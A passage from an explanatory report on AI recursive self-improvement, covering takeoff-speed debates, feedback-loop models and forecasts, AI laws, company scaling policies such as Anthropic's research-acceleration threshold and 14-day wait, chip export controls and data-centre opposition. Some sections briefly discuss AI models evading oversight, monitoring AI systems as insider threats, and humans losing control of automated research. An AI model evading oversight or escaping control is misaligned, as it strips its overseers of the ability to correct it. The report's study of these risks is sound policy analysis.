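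Hanson tested this against history. If changes to the process of invention matter most, they should coincide with the biggest jumps in growth. Of five major events in the fossil record, perhaps two fitted. Writing appeared at about the same time as farming, but few people could write and it did little to help farmers. Hanson asked why the next such change should speed up growth if the earlier ones had no clear link with it. Yudkowsky later objected that growth is a poor measure of better design. If wolves evolve to hunt 20 per cent better but need 10 per cent more energy, the same supply of prey feeds fewer wolves.

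Hanson's question is a good challenge to the argument from history, but the case for an explosion depends instead on returns on AI research being high enough for each improvement to make the next one possible. His more lasting point was that the ability to change itself doesn't give an AI the wisdom to do it well. Tests of research judgement now measure something close to that wisdom.

Hanson also listed what determines how far a leading firm can get ahead. Its lead tends to be larger when success depends on a few crucial choices or when winning one round helps it win the next, and smaller when firms buy from one another and can learn from one another's work. Yudkowsky agreed with the list and added how fast a competitor's output becomes its own input.

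The history of language models supports parts of both views. The leading AI companies are large and buy chips and expert training data from other firms, much as Hanson would have expected. Their models are often close in ability, as Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra were on the scientists' follow-up problems. But a single kind of model now handles programming, mathematics and law. If two changes produced most of the gain in training efficiency up to 2023, a few big insights also matter more than Hanson thought.

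The newest feedback loop runs inside companies that try to keep their methods secret. Anthropic removed much of METR's best evidence because it might help other developers. Hanson lists fewer leaks as one factor that widens the gap between first and second place. However, Lifland and colleagues think that if a company soon trains an AI able to take over its research, China will probably be able to steal the training recipe, and maybe the model itself.

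### Christiano's case for continuous progress

Paul Christiano, who helped invent the method of training language models from human feedback, revived the case for gradual change in a 2018 post, *Takeoff Speeds*. He argued that a worse version of a technology is easier to build, so it usually comes first, and that a slightly worse version of a world-changing AI would have almost as big an impact. He therefore expected the world to be changing very quickly before superintelligence arrives, and an AI that improves itself slowly to come before one that does so quickly.

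*Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* reports Christiano's testable prediction that world output will double over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. A four-year doubling requires growth averaging about 19 per cent a year.

Nuclear weapons are the best-known exception to this pattern, because the first bombs were far more powerful than any earlier explosive. Another possible exception is the jump from chimpanzees to humans. Christiano considers this a weak comparison, since evolution wasn't selecting apes for their ability to do science, whereas companies will try to make every generation of AI as useful as possible. Yudkowsky answered that progress might look smooth only in retrospect.

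Continuous progress can still be very fast. *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* describes an earlier model by Tom Davidson in which AI takes about three years to go from being able to do 20 per cent of jobs, weighted by economic value, to being able to do all of them. Significantly superhuman AI follows within another year.

Christiano was largely right about self-improvement. AI started to speed up research while people still did essential parts of it, and weak help came before strong help. His prediction that world output would double over four years before it doubled in one looks less secure. Output is still growing by only about 3 per cent a year, and in November 2026 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (*Paul Christiano*, 2026) that there was about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if developers didn't slow down. If superintelligence arrived that soon and output then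 doubled within a year, there would have been no four-year doubling first. The prediction could still hold if the economy took several years to make use of the new systems.

### What each feedback loop has to wait for

Whether one company could produce an intelligence explosion alone depends on which parts of AI development have to improve. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) distinguishes three feedback loops. In the software loop, AI improves algorithms and training data. In the chip technology loop, AI does the research now done by companies such as Nvidia, which designs chips; TSMC, which makes them; and ASML, which builds the machines that print them. In the chip production loop, AI and robots mine the raw materials and build and run the factories.

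They measure the room for improvement in "effective compute", which is computing power multiplied by algorithmic efficiency.

| Loop | Main delay | Chance that it accelerates by itself | Room for growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | About 3 months to train a new model | 50% | Trillionfold |
| Chip technology | Many months to adapt factories and print new chips | 65% | Millionfold |
| Chip production | Years to build new factories | 80% | 100,000-fold, using energy captured on Earth |

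The slower loops are more likely to accelerate. Historically, computing power per dollar doubled about five times for each doubling of all the inputs to hardware research, though Davidson and colleagues expect fewer doublings if only the amount of thinking increases. Chip production needs few new ideas to grow. If robots can build everything required to make more robots, twice as many robots can build twice as much, and with any improvement in their design they can build more than that.

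The loops also reinforce one another. Davidson and colleagues put the chance of acceleration at 75 per cent for software and chip technology together, and 90 per cent for all three loops. These estimates, which they call very rough, leave out regulation and conflict. The order of the delays is much better established than the probabilities, since nobody has yet seen AI run even one of these loops without people.

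A company with enough chips could run the software loop largely by itself, which is close to what Yudkowsky had in mind. The second loop would need the co-operation of chip firms in several countries. The third would also need mining, construction and energy, so an explosion that depended on it would look much more like Hanson's. If the software loop is strong enough to accelerate without the other two, it will probably do so before they have much effect.

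In one of their scenarios, software improvement accelerates, reaches about a thousandfold, and then slows, and further progress has to wait for better chips and more factories. In another, the software loop never accelerates, and progress starts at roughly the pace of 2020 to 2024 but eventually becomes extremely fast. In a third, software improves at least a millionfold in only months and produces technology that shortens the delays in the other two loops.

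### Letting revenue pay for the next model

AI companies don't have to wait for robots to get more chips, because they can sell access to today's models and spend the money. Cunningham and colleagues add this to their model. Better AI brings in more revenue, which pays for computing power and data, which make the AI better. With these economic loops included, the condition for self-sustaining acceleration becomes

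(software loop) + (revenue spent on training compute and data) + (revenue spent on research compute) > 1

Each term measures how strongly better AI leads to still better AI by one route. Suppose the first term, the software loop, is 0.6, roughly what their September estimate implied. If 1 per cent more capability raises revenue by 0.5 per cent, and 1 per cent more training compute and data raises capability by 0.6 per cent, the second term is 0.5 × 0.6, or 0.3. If the third is 0.15, the total is 1.05. Because that is above 1, progress accelerates, although the software loop would have faded by itself. In principle the second term alone could exceed 1, and AI progress would then accelerate even if nobody found a better algorithm.

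The figures for the revenue loops are only illustrative. Cunningham and colleagues note that their condition also requires estimates of five other elasticities, including the effect of capability on output.

Extra chips allow more experiments and the use of algorithms that work only at large scale, so this route could avoid two of the limits on software. But it is slower, because the company has to find customers, collect the money, order the chips and wait for data centres. Partly for this reason, Cunningham and colleagues leave the economic loops out of their main calculation.

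A single company that doubles its revenue can outbid its rivals for chips without raising the market price much, but if every AI company doubles its revenue, they mostly bid up the price until chipmakers expand. The industry's feedback loop can therefore run only as fast as chipmakers increase production, though one successful company might grow faster for a while by outbidding the others. Revenue may also lag behind capability. In the November interview, Patel asked Christiano why revenue growth was slowing if, as METR had found, AI progress had doubled in speed.

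### Models of speed and size

Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden's 2025 paper *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* models only the software loop. The result depends on how much research speeds up when AI takes it over, how quickly returns diminish, and how far software is from its limits. Davidson and Houlden estimate about a 60 per cent chance that a software explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one, and about a 20 per cent chance that it would compress more than ten years into less than one.

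For the return to research, they use a central value of 1.2 and a range of 0.4 to 3.6. As an illustration, suppose full automation cuts the first doubling of efficiency to one month and research effort then grows in step with efficiency. With a return of 0.4, each doubling takes 2.8 times as long as the last, and efficiency rises only eightfold in the first year. Efficiency rises a trillionfold in nine months with a return of 1.2, and in less than three months with 3.6. These last two results are impossible if every step requires a new three-month training run. They suggest that something other than the return to research would limit the speed of progress.

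The AI Futures Project, the group behind Lifland and colleagues' forecast, became known for *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which the intelligence explosion happens in 2027. Its members subsequently forecast later dates. In August 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo, the member who expected the fastest progress, gave a 50 per cent chance of a "superhuman AI researcher" before 2029. The term refers roughly to the point at which a company would rather dismiss all its human researchers than lose its AI.

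After METR's assessment of Anthropic, they brought their forecasts forward again. On 10 November 2026, all of them forecast that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slowed down. They gave a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. They calculated that a speed-up of 1.7 times due to AI was five months ahead of the original scenario.

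They used several methods:

| What they assumed | When a superhuman AI researcher arrives |
|---|---|
| AI's research judgement keeps improving at its recent rate | July or September 2027 |
| The boost that staff report keeps growing exponentially | Mid-2028 |
| Anthropic's shares of automated work keep changing as they have | Late 2027 |
| Each ECI point keeps adding more to research than the last | July or December 2027 |
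| Their full model, keeping only simulations that match a 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |

The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the methods rely heavily on the same few measurements from one company. The full model is the only one in the table that includes the further speed-up from automation, but it initially gave a speed-up as large as the present one a very low probability. The simulations that match the present are therefore extreme ones, and they may match it for the wrong reasons. Requiring them to also match a speed-up of 1.2 times in May makes the date later.

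Cotra had reached a similar conclusion four days earlier with a shorter argument. If AI already makes researchers about ten times as fast, better AI will make them faster still, and they will build the next AI sooner. If this acceleration compounds, she writes, the "naive extrapolation" leads to superintelligence within a year.

Progress will compound only if AI's boost to research grows faster than research gets harder, and that boost may already have to grow very quickly just to sustain Anthropic's present pace. Davidson thinks a shortage of compute for experiments, or algorithms that need ever larger training runs, could still hold progress back. He counts METR's failure to find a serious bottleneck as slight evidence against this, and concludes that an explosion has become more likely but "could still go either way".

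### Naam's objections

The futurist and novelist Ramez Naam expects AI to advance very quickly but doubts that this will lead to an intelligence explosion. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (Naam, 2026), he estimates that the self-improvement loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. His chart of the loop's strength links to the model by Cunningham and colleagues, whose own rough estimate was less pessimistic.

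Naam argues that real research is harder than benchmarks make it look, and that impressive gains on particular measures bring sharply diminishing returns. In his view, keeping up the pace takes exponentially more resources, so researchers may need better AI just to stop progress from slowing. He also saw no sign of runaway acceleration.

Naam's estimate may be too low for Anthropic, given METR's later finding. If the loop must become five to ten times stronger to reach a strength of 1, its present strength is between 0.1 and 0.2, which would eventually raise the pace of progress by 11 to 25 per cent. If AI alone has already raised Anthropic's pace by 70 per cent, the loop's strength there must be at least 0.4.

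However, METR would not have been surprised by an overall speed-up of only 1.3 times. If AI caused 80 per cent of that increase, it raised the pace by 24 per cent, just within Naam's range. Naam would also be close to right if a change in training methods, rather than AI's help, caused most of the speed-up.

METR's report has weakened Naam's claim that there was no sign of acceleration much more than it has weakened his point about diminishing returns. A feedback loop of 0.4 is still well short of the 1 needed for an explosion, and AI that offsets the rising difficulty of research can be extremely valuable without producing one. Naam accepts that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that he could be making the same mistake.

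### What forecasters expected, and what has happened

In METR's 2025 pilot study, *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*, experts gave a 20 per cent chance of a threefold acceleration in AI progress by 2029. Superforecasters, who have a strong record of accurate prediction, gave 8 per cent. By October 2026, METR's best guess for Anthropic was a twofold acceleration, and threefold was about the highest it found plausible. That estimate covers only one company, but a twofold acceleration more than two years before 2029 makes both probabilities look low.

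Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, has estimated a 60 per cent chance that an AI will be able to build its own successor by the end of 2028. No known system can do this yet. Models have taken over much of the engineering involved, but they still do badly at choosing and pursuing open questions on their own.

Forecasters still disagreed in November 2026. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Kokotajlo gave a more than 50 per cent chance that an explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. Ege Erdil, lead author on the study of returns to software research, put the chance at about 20 per cent, and his median date for full automation was 2040. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at a little under 50 per cent. He pointed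 out that when growth is exponential, small changes in acceleration can move the dates a lot. The AI Futures Project's forecasts are an example of this.

Most of these forecasts estimate when a milestone will arrive, while Bostrom's scale measures how long it takes to get from human level to superintelligence. Erdil's median of 2040, for instance, is compatible with a takeoff of any length. The models that do estimate duration mostly fall in the same category on Bostrom's scale.

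| Model or forecast | Result | On Bostrom's scale |
|---|---|---|
| Davidson's earlier model | Superhuman AI within a year of AI that can do every job | Moderate |
| Davidson and Houlden | Probably more than three years of progress in under a year | Moderate, if that is enough to reach superintelligence |
| Davidson and colleagues, without a software explosion | Slow start, then doublings in months or less | Moderate or slow |
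| Lifland and colleagues | AI takes over AI research in 2027 and perhaps all white-collar work before 2028 | Moderate |
| Cotra's extrapolation | Superintelligence within a year | Moderate |
| Naam | No self-sustaining loop soon | Slow, if there is a takeoff |

### Could it take minutes or days?

In March 2025, Davidson and colleagues wrote that a takeoff this fast was very unlikely, because computing power is limited and training a leading model takes about three months. They added that the latest language models were arguably already human-level by the standards of Bostrom's time, and superintelligence hadn't followed. If the takeoff began when they wrote this, it has already lasted far longer than days.

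Someone could still start timing later, when AI takes over all of AI research. Developers would then have to avoid the three-month wait for a training run. With the same chips, training a model of a given ability in one day instead of 90 requires a 90-fold gain in efficiency. A company could instead use that gain to train a much better model over three months, so choosing faster rounds means making smaller improvements in each one. By Davidson and colleagues' measure, a jump like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 takes a thousandfold increase in effective compute, and a 90-fold gain is about two-thirds of such a jump.

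Changes made after pretraining are quicker. Developers could test some of them in a day, and selected ones have improved performance as much as a 5- to 30-fold increase in training compute would. But a 30-fold increase is only half the jump from one GPT generation to the next, and developers would soon run out of the best changes of this kind.

Davidson and colleagues suggest that effective compute might double every day or so at the theoretical maximum. Even chip production might conceivably grow that fast, since a fruit fly population can double its number of brains in about a day, though fly brains can't run arbitrary programs. At one doubling a day, each GPT-sized jump would take ten days, and using up the estimated room for better software would take 40 days. For a takeoff to last only a few days at that rate, superintelligence would have to be less than one GPT-sized jump above human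 level.

An intelligence explosion that took only minutes would require a different kind of discovery. Davidson and colleagues estimate that training the first AI to match top human experts might take about 100,000 times as much computation as a person uses to learn. If that training took three months and someone then found an algorithm that learns as efficiently as a person, the same chips could, in principle, do a human lifetime's worth of learning in about 80 seconds.

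This is the surplus of computing power that *Foom & Doom 1* predicts. Training would probably take longer in practice, because some steps have to wait for earlier ones. More importantly, researchers would have to find nearly the whole 100,000-fold gain in one step, without long experiments or first using smaller improvements to train better models. Nothing in the record of language models resembles that. The largest single gain that Gundlach and colleagues measured came from the Transformer. It was a few hundredfold at the scale of 2023, and it grew over years as companies bought more chips.

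## Do existing laws and company rules restrain it?

Suppose an AI company trains a model, decides not to sell it, and sets thousands of copies to work on its successor. As of December 2026, no law in the United States or the European Union limits how much of the research those copies may do or how soon they may start. Their AI laws mostly require the largest developers to plan for disasters and report on their plans. The only rules on the pace of automated research are those companies have written for themselves.

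### What the laws require

| Rule | Trigger | Does it cover a model used only inside the company? | Enforcer | Can it stop development? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10^25 arithmetic operations in training, and a place on the EU market | Unclear | European Commission | No, but the Commission can take a model off the EU market |
| EU code of practice | A company signs it | Yes, during the development of a model it plans to sell | European Commission, through the Act | Only if the company judges its own risks unacceptable |
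| California's SB 53 | More than 10^26 operations; most duties also need annual revenue above $500 million | Yes | State attorney general | No |
| New York's RAISE Act | Much the same as California's, from 1 January 2027 | Yes | State attorney general | No |

Under the EU AI Act, a developer whose model passes the threshold must notify the Commission within two weeks. It must also test the model, reduce any "systemic risks", protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. Fines can reach 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

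The Act exempts research and development that takes place before a model goes on the market. Its preamble is ambiguous about models that never do. One sentence exempts a company's own models when it uses them for purely internal processes, but under the next, models with systemic risk should always meet the relevant obligations. A company could therefore argue that its private research model falls outside the Act, but the Commission could dispute that. Even if the Commission won, its strongest power would be to restrict or end the model's sale in Europe, so the company could keep using it for research in an American data centre.

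The Commission's code of practice, published in July 2025, gives companies a voluntary way to show that they comply with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, and Meta refused. The code lists the ability to automate AI research among the possible sources of systemic risk, and signatories promise to continue developing a model only if they find its risks acceptable. This is the closest European rules come to restraining self-improvement, but each company defines "acceptable" for itself.

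California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, explicitly covers companies' internal use of AI models. A large developer must publish a framework describing how it manages catastrophic risks, including the risk that a model it uses internally will evade oversight. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of its assessments of internal use, normally every three months. But the law counts a risk as catastrophic only if a single incident could cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. A company would not have to report that its research had doubled in speed unless it thought this made such an incident more likely.

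SB 53 sets a maximum penalty of $1 million per violation. Epoch AI puts Anthropic's spending on research and development compute in 2025 at $4.1 billion, so the maximum penalty equals about two hours of that spending.

SB 53 also requires a developer to follow the framework it publishes, which could turn company promises into legal duties. But the developer can amend the framework if it publishes its reasons. Anthropic keeps a separate document for complying with SB 53, so breaking its better-known safety policy would not automatically break the law.

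New York's legislators passed a bill that would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill, the RAISE Act, in December 2025 after she and the legislators agreed on changes. The amended version drops that ban and largely copies California's law. It gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, while California generally allows 15 days, and it creates an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services.

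These laws give outsiders little information about self-improvement. Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026) noted in *When AI Builds AI*, the report of an expert workshop, that the new transparency laws did not focus on signs of automated AI research and that evidence about it came almost entirely from what companies chose to release. Companies often use new models for their own research before releasing them. Participants disagreed about how likely an intelligence explosion was, but Toner and colleagues warned that research could accelerate enormously in secret, with few visible effects until the resulting systems began to operate outside the company.

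### Federal policy

In October 2023, President Biden ordered companies to tell the US government when they trained models with more than 10^26 operations, whether or not they planned to release them. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office in January 2025.

The Trump administration has since tried to weaken the state laws. An executive order of December 2025 directed the Justice Department to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, threatened some states' broadband funding, and called for legislation to override state rules. The order cannot itself overturn SB 53 or the RAISE Act, which would take a court ruling or an act of Congress. The Senate had voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to remove a ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. The argument was still going on in late 2026, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a federal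 law that would set a minimum standard and let states go further.

The administration took a different approach in September 2026, when Trump and six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Such controls could cover research models as well as products. However, the accord creates no legally binding rules (Kanchwala, 2026, *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*). The White House was considering whether to give it legal force, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026).

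### Anthropic's threshold for automated research

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy contains the most detailed published rule about the speed of automated research. The policy is voluntary, and Anthropic (2023) has revised it many times. The current version took effect in July 2026.

Zinner (2026) explains in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that one of the two ways to meet the policy's threshold is to build a model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. Anthropic says that Claude Mythos 5.2, which it released in November, does not seem close to being able to do this.

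The other is "dramatically accelerated progress". It requires Anthropic to observe or expect two years' worth of normal progress in one year. Automated research, as opposed to more staff or chips, must plausibly account for a substantial part of the increase. The trend must also seem likely to bring still greater acceleration if it continued.

This last condition matters because progress could double in pace without accelerating further. So when Anthropic declares that it has met this threshold, it is also predicting that progress will probably keep speeding up, though that may require more chips and staff.

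Anthropic made that declaration in documents for investors while it was preparing to sell shares to the public. In its prospectus of 26 October, it warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November it added that this had happened before, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 9 November it judged that Mythos 5.2 did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The next day it wrote that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. The two judgements can both be true, because the earlier one was only about Mythos 5.2.

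Two days later, Zinner could find no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. Investors can sue over a misleading prospectus, so a company has a strong reason to disclose anything that might matter to them. In this case, ordinary securities law seems to have led to a clearer public statement about self-improvement than any of the AI laws did. But the evidence behind the statement wasn't disclosed, and Anthropic hasn't said which future models it has in mind or how much acceleration it expects from them.

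### METR's reviews

Anthropic's determination in November followed months of disagreement about whether it had already crossed the threshold. In its review of the August risk report, METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had crossed the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking they had not. METR's complaint was partly about wording; according to Brinsa, it suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than the public report's "less than two".

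Cotra concluded in November that Anthropic had crossed the threshold, after reading METR's later assessment of the speed-up. But METR's range of plausible figures was so wide that a threshold of exactly two leaves the company a lot of room to decide when it has crossed it. Anthropic's policy partly deals with this by counting expected as well as observed acceleration. Benchmarks show how fast research was going when the company built its current models, so the company would act too late if it waited for them to confirm a doubling.

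METR had been harsher about the February 2026 risk report. It agreed that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, but mainly because of evidence that came out after the model's release. METR would probably have disagreed based on the report's evidence alone. Anthropic had counted one missing survey answer as a "no" and had overlooked the possibility that research could speed up a lot before AI could do all of it. The July policy's test for dramatic acceleration covers that possibility.

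METR's reviews put pressure on Anthropic to justify its claims, but METR has no power to make the company slow down.

### What happens when Anthropic crosses the line?

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitment to stop training or deploying more capable models if the required safeguards weren't ready. It argued that if careful developers paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the world could end up less safe. The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do itself from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic writes of the more demanding industry recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

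Crossing the threshold therefore triggers extra work but not a halt. Zinner lists Anthropic's main plans. The company intends to record all critical AI development activity and use AI to search the records for security threats and worrying behaviour by insiders, "humans as well as AI systems themselves". It also plans ambitious security research, systematic tests of whether its models have dangerous goals, and internal attacks on its safeguards that are meant to find more weaknesses than outside bug hunters do. It wants outsiders to review its risk reports. In its November filing, the company said it was still "evaluating the implications" of having met the threshold.

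These measures address a real danger. Anthropic warned investors that as Claude does more of the research, the company could lose sight of processes that then become hard for any person or group to understand and control. Better records would help people notice if this happened. Reviewing those records might slow the research a little, but none of the measures limits how much research Claude does.

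Anthropic's leaders decide whether the company has crossed a threshold and how it should respond. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to protect the company's public mission, is formally a check on them. It can request an outside review of a risk report, but according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*, it had not done so for the August report. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) interprets the prospectus as letting the founders largely run the company through a special class of share, and overrule the Trust if employees support them.

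### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets two levels for self-improvement. A model reaches "High" if it helps every OpenAI researcher as much as a very good mid-career research engineer would. It reaches "Critical" if it amounts to a superhuman research scientist, or if for several months it lets OpenAI produce new generations of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024.

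OpenAI requires stronger security at High, and it promises to halt further development at Critical until it has worked out what safeguards it would need. This promise is firmer than Anthropic's, but OpenAI's speed threshold is much higher. For the pace to settle at five times the old one, the feedback loop must have a strength of 0.8, which is still below the level at which acceleration sustains itself. OpenAI's threshold could therefore give some warning of an explosion, but the warning might be short because the company has to wait several months to confirm the speed-up.

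A group of OpenAI staff called the Safety Advisory Group recommends what to do, the company's leadership decides, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. The framework also lets OpenAI relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, provided OpenAI says publicly that it is doing so.

The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets one threshold for AI that substantially speeds up AI progress compared with historical rates, and another for AI that can do all the work of any Google team improving AI, at about the same cost. At these levels, the company reviews a written argument that the risks are acceptable before using the model internally on a large scale and before releasing it. Reviewing the argument before large-scale internal use is the right timing, because a model can start to speed up research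 as soon as staff have access to it, but Google's own governance bodies judge the argument.

### Anthropic's 14-day wait

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic adopted a rule that directly limits self-improvement. After it finishes training a model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using that model for research to make future models more capable. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reported that the wait could grow over time. Amodei has proposed a legally required wait of 60 to 90 days for the whole industry.

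Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, finds the 14-day wait absurdly short. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he calculates that if six more generations of Claude would take AI beyond human control, six such waits would delay that by 84 days.

Even that figure overstates the delay, as Häggström recognises, because it assumes that research stops during each wait. Anthropic can carry on with its previous model. If the new model makes research 20 per cent faster than the old one did, using the old one for 14 days delays progress by a little over two days, or 14 days over six generations. If each new model doubles the speed of research, the delay is a week per wait, or 42 days over six.

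The wait would matter more in a very fast takeoff. If each model has to wait two weeks before it can help build the next, there can be at most 26 generations a year, however clever the models become. That would rule out an explosion in which AI goes through many generations within days. But the wait begins only when Anthropic trains a new frontier model, so better software around an existing model might not trigger it. Amodei also calls Anthropic's voluntary steps experiments rather than permanent commitments, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*.

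Anthropic's other recent steps may slow it more. The company postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January at the earliest. It is moving more than a hundred technical staff to safety and security, including some of the senior people who had been making its models more capable. It has also delayed full internal use of one frontier model. But its pause in releasing new frontier models to the public does not in itself slow research inside the company.

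### Should a company stop on its own?

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues against stopping AI development because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, the benefits are great, and safe development is possible. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. He also argues that a leading company can pull others towards better practices. He says that when recruits tell rival companies they chose Anthropic because of some safety measure, those companies become much more interested in that measure.

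Häggström thinks a company on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay doing so, whatever its competitors do. Mowshowitz doubts that Anthropic is as willing to make sacrifices for safety as it suggests. As he reads its October prospectus, Anthropic presents recursive self-improvement, or "closing the loop", as the core of its business plan and warns that it will lose to its rivals without it. A company that tells investors this has a strong financial reason to keep its own limits loose.

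The steps Anthropic announced in November show that it will accept some delay even if its rivals don't. But Amodei notes that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If he is right, and the others carried on, a complete stop by the leader would delay the most advanced AI by only a few months. One company's rules could therefore prevent an intelligence explosion inside that company, but they could hold back the field for long only if its rivals adopted similar rules.

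## Would limits on chips, electricity and data centres slow it?

AI companies need chips, buildings to put them in and electricity to run them. Governments restrict all three, and their rules are binding, unlike the companies' own policies. The aim is rarely to slow self-improvement. The United States limits chip exports to stay ahead of China, and local officials turn down data centres because residents worry about water supplies and electricity bills.

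### Chips that Chinese companies can't rent

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, so some Chinese companies have used chips in other countries. In July 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology director, accused the Chinese company Moonshot of using restricted Nvidia chips in Thailand, probably to train its models. Neither company responded to requests for comment, according to *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026).

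A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is meant to close this gap. BIS (2026), the Commerce Department bureau that runs export controls, says the rule should stop companies from using remote access to get round the limits on physical shipments. Morrison Foerster's legal guide, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), explains that suppliers need a licence if they know their chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to Chinese companies. The threshold is equivalent to about 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which is tiny by the standards of a leading AI company. Data centres already above it have 90 days to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for shipments to Thailand, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Brazil, with an exception for American companies.

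The threshold applies to each data centre or group of linked data centres, so a Chinese company might still be able to rent a few hundred chips from each of many unconnected ones. That would be enough for small experiments but not for a large training run, which needs many thousands of chips working together.

Moonshot usually releases a major model every six months. Unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) say it expects this to become 12 months or more if it loses all its overseas computing power. This is a worst-case forecast made a week after the rule took effect, and the real effect may not be measurable for months. Even then, the cause of any slowdown may be unclear, because American AI companies are also trying to stop Chinese rivals from training models on the output of American ones. The Information's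 *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future* describes Chinese developers as under pressure from both the chip curbs and these efforts.

### Permits, power and protests

In the United States, a data centre developer typically needs planning permission, a source of electricity, and environmental permits for cooling water and any on-site generators. Officials can delay a project by withholding any of these. By August 2026, at least one city or county in most states had moved to pause construction (Aton, *Coming to a county near you*, 2026). New York has introduced the first statewide moratorium on new "hyperscale" (very large) data centres. Data Center Watch's *Briefing 09/24/2026* (2026) describes this as part of a trend towards restricting data centres before anyone proposes one.

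Data Center Watch tracks local opposition to data centres. The table combines its figures from Fortune's *Communities are blocking billions in data centers* (2026), Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* and TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026).

| Period | US projects that opponents blocked or delayed | Planned investment |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | At least 48 | $156 billion |
| January to March 2026 | At least 75 | $130 billion |
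| April to June 2026 | 45 | $68 billion |

Many of these projects may still go ahead. In Saline, Michigan, construction of a $16 billion data centre began weeks after residents voted against it. Outright cancellations are rarer but increasing. Fortune counts six in 2024, 25 in 2025 and more than 20 in the first quarter of 2026. Cancellations then doubled in the third quarter, halting an estimated $64 billion of investment, according to *Data center cancellations double* (McLaren, 2026). That is nearly as much investment as opponents had blocked or delayed in the second quarter.

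The research firm SemiAnalysis expects the world to add more than 50 gigawatts of data centre capacity in 2027, roughly as much as it had built in total by the end of 2024 (Eliahou Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Patel, *Datacenters 2027*, 2026). More than 300 local moratoria on data centres in the United States cover areas with about 21 gigawatts of planned capacity. But Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects* reports that SemiAnalysis expects delays to only 2.3 gigawatts of this, compared with 38 gigawatts due to open in 2027. Most of the other projects already have legal protection or won't need the affected permit until the moratorium ends.

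A loss of 2.3 gigawatts out of 38 is about 6 per cent, which companies would make up in less than a month if computing power grows 2.5-fold a year. SemiAnalysis sells its data to investors in this industry. Others have been gloomier. In July, Patrizio (2026) reported a warning in *Up to 50% of data center capacity slated for 2026* that half of that year's planned capacity could arrive late.

State governments could have more effect than counties, especially on data centres due in 2028. SemiAnalysis expects the United States to add 62 gigawatts that year, nearly 30 per cent of it in Texas, and most of those projects haven't started construction. In September 2026 Governor Greg Abbott extended a pause on data centre approvals to environmental permits, as Cobler reported in *Texas pauses environmental permit approval for data centers* (2026). The extension also held up developers who had planned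 to generate their own electricity instead of waiting for the grid. In *The Datacenter Backlash Goes Bipartisan*, Barkin, Ma and Knuhtsen (2026) called a prolonged freeze in Texas the biggest single risk to their forecast.

Texas's pause on environmental permits for data centres lasted about eight weeks. Regulators had resumed reviewing permits by 18 November (Scripps News, *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers*, 2026). The pause was also incomplete, as two non-profit groups found 35 permitting actions in the weeks after Abbott ordered it (Baddour, *Texas Continued Permitting Data Centers After Abbott's Pause, Report Finds*, 2026). Oregon's freeze on air and water permits is due to last until July 2027, but Oregon is a smaller market.

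### What a shortage slows first

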